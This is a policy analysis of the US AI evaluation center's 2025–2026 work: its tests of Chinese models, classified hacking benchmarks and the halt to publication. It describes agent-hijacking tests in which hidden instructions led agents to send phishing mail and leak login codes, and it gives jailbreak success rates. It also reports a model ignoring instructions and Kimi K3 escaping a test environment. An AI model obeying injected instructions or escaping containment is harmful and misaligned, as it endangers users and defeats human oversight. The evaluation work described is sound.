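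Deception, which Biden's 2023 order listed as a concern, has not returned in the same way. The center's current duties cover hidden malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems, and no entry on its list is mainly about whether an American model misleads its operators. The study of cheating comes closest. Unpublished tests may cover the subject, since developers would prefer to discuss deceptive behavior in private.

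### General evaluation work

NIST's laboratory kept producing general tools for testing AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency had set up AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Data that developers don't have are useful for this because a model trained on the test questions can score well by repeating memorized answers.

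In August NIST released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organization decides what it needs to know about an AI system, then assembles a set of "events", as in a decathlon, to produce data on the system. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the four-stage method is meant to work for anything from simple statistical models to agents.

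A hospital could use TEVV-Athlon to test whether a system that ranks patients by urgency works equally well for all of them, and a landlord could use it to test tenant-screening software for racial discrimination, but each would have to choose to test for these things. The 2023 framework was also voluntary, but it listed fairness among the things to check. With TEVV-Athlon, a landlord who would rather not know about discrimination can leave it out and still design a sound evaluation.

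## The evaluations of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the center published six reports on Chinese models. In the first, it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on topics ranging from mathematics to politics. By the summer of 2026, it was mainly testing models' hacking ability and safeguards against misuse. Each score applies only to the model and date given, and newer models have since overtaken most of those tested.

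### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The center released its results on September 30, 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

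The center ran copies of the DeepSeek models itself instead of using the company's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore apply to the models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own app might filter answers differently.

| Measure | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks |
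| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of malicious requests, and the American models answered 8 percent |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading ones as American models |
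| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January |

**Capability** is the share of tasks a model completes correctly. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 74 percent. The gap was much smaller in science and mathematics. In results CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 86 percent on questions from the Stanford Math Tournament, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5 and 82 percent for Opus 4. Lutnick's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" fits the hacking results far better than the mathematics results.

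**Cost** is the total amount spent to finish the work. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes long answers or needs several attempts. The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

**Agent hijacking** tests measure how often an agent in a simulated workplace obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. According to NIST, the center used AgentDojo for its first experiments in January 2025. AgentDojo is a free testing program from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In the simulated DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

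The figure of 12 times is an average ratio, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked. It could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. For one attack, Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

The jailbreak tests combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 answered 94 percent of the requests. This figure does not show whether the answers would have helped a criminal, which the center examined more closely in 2026.

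To measure party narratives, evaluators asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers agreed with inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The behavior behind the ratio of four was therefore uncommon even in DeepSeek's answers, and the gap was smaller in English, the language most Americans would use.

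The adoption figures came from websites that distribute models or pass on users' queries. DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about a quarter more than the American open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) used for comparison. The rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads is less informative, because the count started around the time DeepSeek became well known for releasing R1 in January 2025, and because one download can serve thousands of people or none.

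### Which measures bear on safety

The hijacking and jailbreak tests bear directly on safety, whoever made the model.

Cost, adoption and mathematics scores mainly show who is ahead. They don't measure how dangerous a model is, though they can help estimate how many people a dangerous model might affect.

Hacking scores are relevant to both security and competition. A high score for an open-weight model is a warning to anyone who runs a computer network, and the gap between that score and the best American score measures how close the AI race is. Tests of whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives address a different security concern, foreign influence.

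The center compared costs on "all 13 performance benchmarks", so at least 13 of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, leaving no more than six for hijacking, jailbreaks and politics. Both this balance and the selection of models by nationality are what one would expect from competition framing. Two months earlier, the Action Plan had directed the center to evaluate Chinese models. Still, the most useful results for a business choosing a model were those on hijacking and jailbreaks, where DeepSeek did very badly.

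### Two reports without security tests

| Model and date of report | Capability | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
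| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | No | During hacking tests | No | No | No |

For more than nine months after the first report, the center published no hijacking or jailbreak results for a new Chinese model. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly measured how well the models performed.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40 percent on Cybench, a hacking test, but "modest" is a less apt description of the results on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where Kimi scored 51 percent and DeepSeek scored 37 percent.

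The center also measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the party's talking points in four languages. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic. The evaluators had added questions since September, so they warned against comparing these figures with the earlier ones. A month after its release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage.

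The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), dropped the political questions. None of the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 includes a score for party narratives, although the Action Plan specifically asked for such research. The center may have continued this research without publishing the results. But dropping the measure would be odd if the reports were mainly meant to embarrass China.

### From test scores to months behind

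The best-known result from the V4 Pro report is that the model was "about 8 months" behind the most capable publicly released American models. To get this figure, the center first combined each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

The method, item response theory, comes from school examinations. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, using this formula, written here in the points on the center's charts:

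Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability) ÷ 400</sup>)

Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance of solving it.

The same 400 points can make very different changes to a percentage score:

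| Weaker model's chance | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

Easy tests therefore hide differences between models. In its report on V4 Pro, the center said that the odds triple every 200 points, which is the same scale apart from rounding.

V4 Pro was rated 800 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 mini was rated 749, plus or minus 46 points, and V4 Pro's rating was uncertain by 28 points either way, so the center could not confidently say which of the two was better.

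The center converted points into months by finding the American model with a similar rating, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro. This figure measures the time between public releases. It doesn't show when each company had the ability internally, or how long DeepSeek would need to match GPT-5.5.

The result also depends on the mix of tests. The center gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The results table lists only one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. V4 Pro's score on that test apparently counted as much as its scores on three mathematics tests combined, all of which were at least 96 percent.

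### GLM-5.2 and the return of security tests

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By those dates, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

The evaluations do not establish that China has closed two months of the gap since V4 Pro, because the GLM-5.2 report lists no test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro had been well behind GPT-5.5 in that field, so leaving it out could make a Chinese model look closer to the frontier. Part of the change may still be real. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar trend using the institute's own hacking tests. It put the lag for GLM-5.2 and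 V4 Pro at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

GLM-5.2 did well at resisting hijacking. The test used four malicious tasks for an agent, each hidden in turn in an email, a calendar event and a document. For each model and each of the 12 combinations, the evaluators tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice scenarios. They then used the most successful one on new scenarios, as a real attacker might, and GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

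Because those attacks were public, the center also ran its automated program, which searches for new ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs per model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attack longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

The jailbreak tests had also improved since 2025. The evaluators wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and tested each model on them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Grading models scored each answer on whether it fully complied and how many relevant details it contained. The second measure matters because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nonsense. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

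The center then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning real software flaws into working attacks, without saying that the purpose was criminal. The model never refused, over as many as 300 turns per task. Its safeguards therefore depended largely on users stating a harmful purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The center graded the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer about a pathogen would count as a safeguard failure. The results therefore measure the model's willingness to help, not how much its answers would help someone cause harm.

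A small part of the report has nothing to do with safety. The center noted that Z.ai's market value had grown from $7 billion when its shares were first listed in January to $65 billion in July, and that its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. These details fit the center's duty to track international competition.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The center tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company planned to let people download it, so network defenders had a little notice.

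One test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where an attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result shows a threat to small, badly protected networks more than to well-defended ones.

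The other main test was ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, the evaluators used only this benchmark to place it on the hacking scale, so its rating was less certain than the others.

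The Kimi K3 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench. The full GLM-5.2 report, based on an assessment the center completed on July 8, gives it 21 percent. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, but it is more than two and a half times the standard error in the earlier report. Changes in the test setup might account for it, so small differences between scores in separate reports shouldn't carry much weight.

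Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, at first only to selected security partners. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws, and that this was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai later made the model's weights public.

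The center published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17 and judged it the most capable open-weight model in that field. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites that assessment and reports separate tests in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude with its safeguards active. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison with Claude deserves some caution.

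Other organizations also tested the model. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Britain and Japan had no duty to promote American AI, so their interest in the same few Chinese models suggests that the models' growing capabilities were reason enough to test them.

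In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. None of the center's reports, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3, describes a test for this. Ignoring instructions is close to loss of control, and the center's duties include searching for hidden malicious behavior in foreign models.

### The choice of models for comparing costs

The center's cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model it picks. For V4 Pro, it ruled out American models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (a word or part of a word), which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

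This rule favors the American side because it removes the expensive models. It also screens models by price per token, although the center argued in 2025 that the cost of finishing a task matters more. A model with a high price per token might be cheaper overall if it solves a task in few tokens, but this rule would exclude it before anyone checked.

The center compared the costs of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini only on tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The center put V4 Pro's cost advantage in a headline, seven months after saying that DeepSeek's models cost more to use.

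UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills. On hacking tasks that both models could always solve, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro, which cost $0.28.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is useful to a business that wants a cheap model for general work, while the British figures are useful to a defender who wants to know how quickly advanced hacking skills are becoming affordable. Neither result supports a general claim that Chinese models are more expensive, or that they are 45 times cheaper.

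### Private tests and Stanford's smaller gap

Outsiders can't check the center's private benchmarks, so they couldn't show that one was badly designed. One of these benchmarks, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, which makes the American lead look large.

Some test questions are kept secret because developers may train models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop tests on which Chinese models did better, but it could still have started with a set that favored American models.

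The American lead also appears on tests that CAISI did not create. CAISI reported scores of 21 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public test developed by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. The British institute, using its own hacking tasks, matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had picked.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a smaller gap between the two countries than the center did. The choice of tests could explain the difference. On three high school mathematics contests in the GLM-5.2 report, every model in the table scored at least 95 percent, so a ranking based on those contests would show almost no gap, while a ranking based on ExploitBench would show a very large gap. The center's figure is more useful for judging hacking risk, but a school choosing an AI mathematics tutor would not need it.

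In several cases the center took care to be fair to the Chinese developers. It reproduced some of their published scores to check that it was running the models properly. For the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

### Politics and promotion

The political tests are harder to defend as neutral. The center asked American models about the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but it did not publish a test of whether any model repeats the American government's narratives. A model trained mainly on American text might well have its own national slant, and these tests wouldn't detect it.

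The center works for the American government, which has a particular interest in foreign influence. That interest is a reasonable basis for choosing the subject, but it doesn't justify treating a low score as evidence that a model is politically neutral.

The argument that the reports are promotional is strongest for the first one, and much of it rests on Lutnick's statement. The later reports contain several results that a promotional office would have left out. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, V4 Pro was cheap, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attacks better than other Chinese models. CAISI (2026) included the GLM-5.2 finding in the short summary on its website, where most readers would see it.

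The hacking tables also show that the most capable attackers were American models. The center tested their maximum ability with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, so the public could not use the versions it tested. Even so, a reader concerned with danger rather than national standing would worry first about Mythos Preview.

### Nationality or openness

The American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed, so people could use them only through the developers' services. The center tested them with the same outside filters that the public gets, and tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone would run a downloaded copy. This is realistic, but it doesn't separate two reasons a Chinese model might do worse: its developer took less care, or no company filters what passes between an open-weight model and its user.

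An American open-weight model would have helped to separate these explanations. The center had included one, gpt-oss, in its first DeepSeek evaluation.

The British institute studied two of the same Chinese models but compared open models with closed ones, while the center's charts compare Chinese models with American ones. The British comparison is more useful to a hospital that wants to run a downloaded model on its own computers. As the center also warned, anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This applies equally to American models.

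## Classified testing and insider accounts since 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which American AI models need special handling because of their hacking ability. The test is classified. Outsiders know about the center's work since then mainly through unnamed officials, letters from members of Congress, and secondhand news stories. The signed letters are the most reliable. An unnamed official may know things that no document shows, but may also be taking sides in a dispute. A news story that only repeats another outlet's account adds no evidence.

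### How Order 14409 works

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of how well AI models carry out cyber operations. They also set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, and they had to consult NIST and several White House officials.
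2. A developer that wants to take part asks whether a model it is still developing is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
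4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, for example by letting a power company search its own systems for flaws before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days end when the first partner gets the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to a few banks on October 1, the agencies could have it from September 1. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Congressional Research Service warns that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that major developers could decline to take part.

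In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the process would catch a mistake. Liu proposes that research centers that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

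The NSA will probably do most of the technical work, although the order names all three agencies. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Treasury works mainly on finance.

### What a hacking threshold leaves out

The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could coach a beginner through making a pathogen would fall below it, so its developer would have no reason to show the model to anyone under this process.

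The gap is probably smaller in practice. The abilities of general-purpose models tend to rise together, so a model that is very good at hacking is usually good at biology too. The order doesn't limit agencies to cyber tests once they have a covered model. The center is also still responsible for biosecurity and chemical weapons, but NIST limits this work to "unclassified evaluations", and the center is a small office without the NSA's standing.

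Loss of control is a larger gap. A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when told to attack, but not whether it would attack without being told. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies on their own. Representative Ro Khanna of California raised a similar case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, writing that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet (Khanna, 2026).

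A hacking score would help estimate how much damage such an agent could do, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they do things nobody asked for. The October guidance on control incidents advises on containing this behavior, but developers can ignore it. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

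Trump did address control in a separate memorandum on June 5, three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum covers systems the agencies use themselves, but not unreliable agents that companies sell to the public. Together, the order and the memorandum fit the pattern in DARPA's research, which addresses control when the armed forces depend on it.

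### A four-day director and three agreements

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. The motive is less well established than the removal. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which Hegseth had labeled a supply chain risk in February, and Khanna writes only that "many believe" this. Neither names anyone who took part in the decision. If they are right, the decision about who would run the government's AI tests had more to do with a feud with one company than with competition with China or fear of cyberattacks.

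On May 5, after Chris Fall replaced Burns, NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov reported that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supply models with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do.

According to the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The figure is the center's own, but an "evaluation" could be a month-long study or a single benchmark. By then the center had published reports on about six of its testing exercises. Unless it was counting very small tests, it had kept most of its results private before anyone told it to stop publishing.

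Reporters and NIST interpreted the agreements differently. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of innovating quickly without guardrails to beat China. NIST presented more continuity. It had renegotiated existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the July 2025 Action Plan, which had already recommended testing American models for national security risks. NIST's account fits the earlier documents better, although it was also the safer one for the center to give.

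Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. But two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

### The June halt and the export controls

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story identifies National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The center would continue to evaluate models internally. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that the center already did.

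Most other accounts of the halt can be traced to this story. The letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) published on June 26 cites it. Khanna cites both it and Transformer, which reports the halt as fact without giving a source. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the *Journal* that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

The center's output only weakly supports the story. NIST lists no update from the center between its May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and July 17, but the center went longer without one in 2025. Industry pressure is not an obvious cause, because OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week earlier.

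Three days after the *Journal*'s story, the government imposed the export control that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

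Transformer relies partly on Politico's reporting and hedges much of this account with words such as "seems" and "appears", so it is uncertain who persuaded whom. Its broader point is better supported, because it found the same pattern when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center could study the right danger and still not affect what officials did about it.

### The secret framework and the move to the White House

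Fall resigned in July after about three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter uses "resigned" in one paragraph and "ousted" in another. News accounts from July and November support "resigned", and the letter gives no details of an ouster. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head, so the center shared its leader with the rest of NIST as the new testing process began.

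On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Companies were due to discuss it at the White House the next day. Stanciuc described the tests as voluntary assessments of models' offensive cyber abilities, which matches the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret more than a month later.

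The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November, Cairncross's office sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The article is better evidence than most of the year's news because the reporters had the letter. It shows that the administration is keeping the rules of the process secret as well as the test results. Publishing the rules for how an agency selects trusted partners would help an attacker very little.

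By then officials were also changing who supervised the center. On October 12, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Officials on each side, who had reason to make the other look difficult, gave different accounts. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official replied, in effect, that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center.

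If the Commerce official was right, the invitation came in about April, well before the June order. Budd's letter supports the idea that control had already shifted. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, which suggests he thought the White House decided what the center could publish.

In November two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions told the Associated Press that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The Information's sources were still in office, so two separate sets of sources agree that the White House was taking a larger role, though The Information's described a planned transfer and the AP's an informal arrangement. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The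 article describes no case in which it had done so.

### What stopped

The same November article reported, too broadly, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The center's list on the NIST website includes three reports on Chinese models since July and guidance on AI incidents from October. The center also published its draft on measuring uplift about two weeks after the article.

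| Kind of publication | Latest before June 9, 2026 | Since June 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on an American model's abilities | December 2024 | None |
| Hacking scores for a PRC model | May 2026 | July 17, July 23, September 17 |
| Hijacking and jailbreak results for a PRC model | September 2025 | July 17 |
| Score for Chinese Communist Party narratives | December 2025 | None in the July reports |
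| Guidance or research on methods | By March 2026 | October 16, November 24 |

The center had stopped reporting on American models long before June 2026. Its last such report was 18 months old when the *Journal* wrote about the halt. The instruction may have blocked reports the center was preparing, but none of the accounts identifies one.

Any pause for Chinese models was short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, the center dated its assessment July 8, and NIST published it on July 17. The assessment gives the company's stock market value as of July 17, so staff were still editing it that day. This looks more like ordinary work than a finished report being held back. Officials either lifted the instruction for Chinese models within six weeks or had never meant it to cover them.

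Khanna is right that the scores for party narratives disappeared, but the June instruction can't be the reason, because the center had already left them out of its May 1 report. Khanna's letter may also explain some of the confusion. The Associated Press wrote that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. In his letter, dated August 13, Khanna asked about both the missing propaganda results and the halt in general.

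CAISI may have started giving less detail about American models in July. Its GLM-5.2 report named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gave their hacking scores. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but gave only averages and didn't name the models. British practice doesn't obviously explain the change, because UK AISI named American models in its own published comparison of hacking skills. However, the Kimi K3 report was short and preliminary, and one example isn't enough to show a new rule.

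The public record best fits a narrow halt in publication, in which the government kept its tests of American models internal, as it always had with most of them, but continued to publish reports on Chinese models and general guidance. The clearest loss in 2026 was public information about the testing system itself, including the agreements, the threshold and the framework.

### The case for secrecy

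According to the *Journal*, the halt came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker could use a test report on failed safeguards to decide where to start, and a ranking of models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal or try to jailbreak.

There are also reasons to hide the benchmark. Secrecy keeps developers from training models on its questions or using the exact threshold to aim just below it. Companies might also refuse to hand over versions without safeguards if they expected the results to appear in the news.

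These arguments are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. The center's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards used private questions, and the report gave only the overall results, so readers learned how often the model refused malicious requests but not how to write one that would succeed. The center could publish the same kind of results for American models, though it would need companies' consent where their contracts promise confidentiality.

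The center's choices about what to publish are also hard to explain by danger alone. In July it reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, had never refused to help build working attacks on software. Although criminals could use that information immediately, it was still worth publishing because network defenders needed it too and officials could not recall a model already on thousands of computers. But defenders could make the same case for learning about weaknesses in American models, which far more American companies use.

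Confidentiality agreements with American developers may account for much of the difference. The pattern would also suit an official who wanted to advertise American strength. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Lutnick used them to declare that the United States still led.

### Competition as an argument for openness

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted that AI posed serious security risks and praised the NSA's expertise. He wanted the center to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

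Senator Budd's case rested largely on competition with China. His office's letter refers to "our fight to maintain American leadership in AI" and credits the center with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd argued that the center's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also thought that open results help American companies and independent researchers build better models and tests, and that secrecy would slow this work when it was meant to protect it.

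Trump had used the same rivalry to justify the order behind the secret tests. The order's stated aims include protecting American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" and strengthening "our global AI dominance". Budd wanted the results published because he saw the race more as a matter of learning quickly and winning customers, whereas someone who sees it mainly as a matter of guarding secrets will want them classified. Competition framing can therefore support either classifying or publishing results.

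Khanna, a Democrat, used the competition framing for a third purpose. He called China the country's "main strategic competitor", criticized the center for no longer publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them. He also asked how the department would respond to Kimi K3's escape, so the framing can support a complaint about missing safety research as well.

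The center released its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after Budd wrote. The timing may be a coincidence, because Z.ai had released the model ten days before his letter and the center had regularly tested important Chinese models. Publishing reports on Chinese models addressed much of his argument without exposing any American developer to new scrutiny. The center's reports that Budd and Khanna cite are all about Chinese models, and neither letter gives an American model as an example of what the public should be able to see.

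## The British comparison

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American center. Britain is the closest available control case because the two bodies both date from November 2023, both have tested mostly American models, and in 2025 both governments told them to concentrate on security. If security framing decided what such a body studies, the two should have much the same program.

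### The official reasons for the new name

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute would study. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start".

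Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He left bias to other programs in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. He told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In his statement that June, by contrast, Lutnick named no other program or agency to work on bias, singled out adversaries' models, and dropped autonomy from the list of risks.

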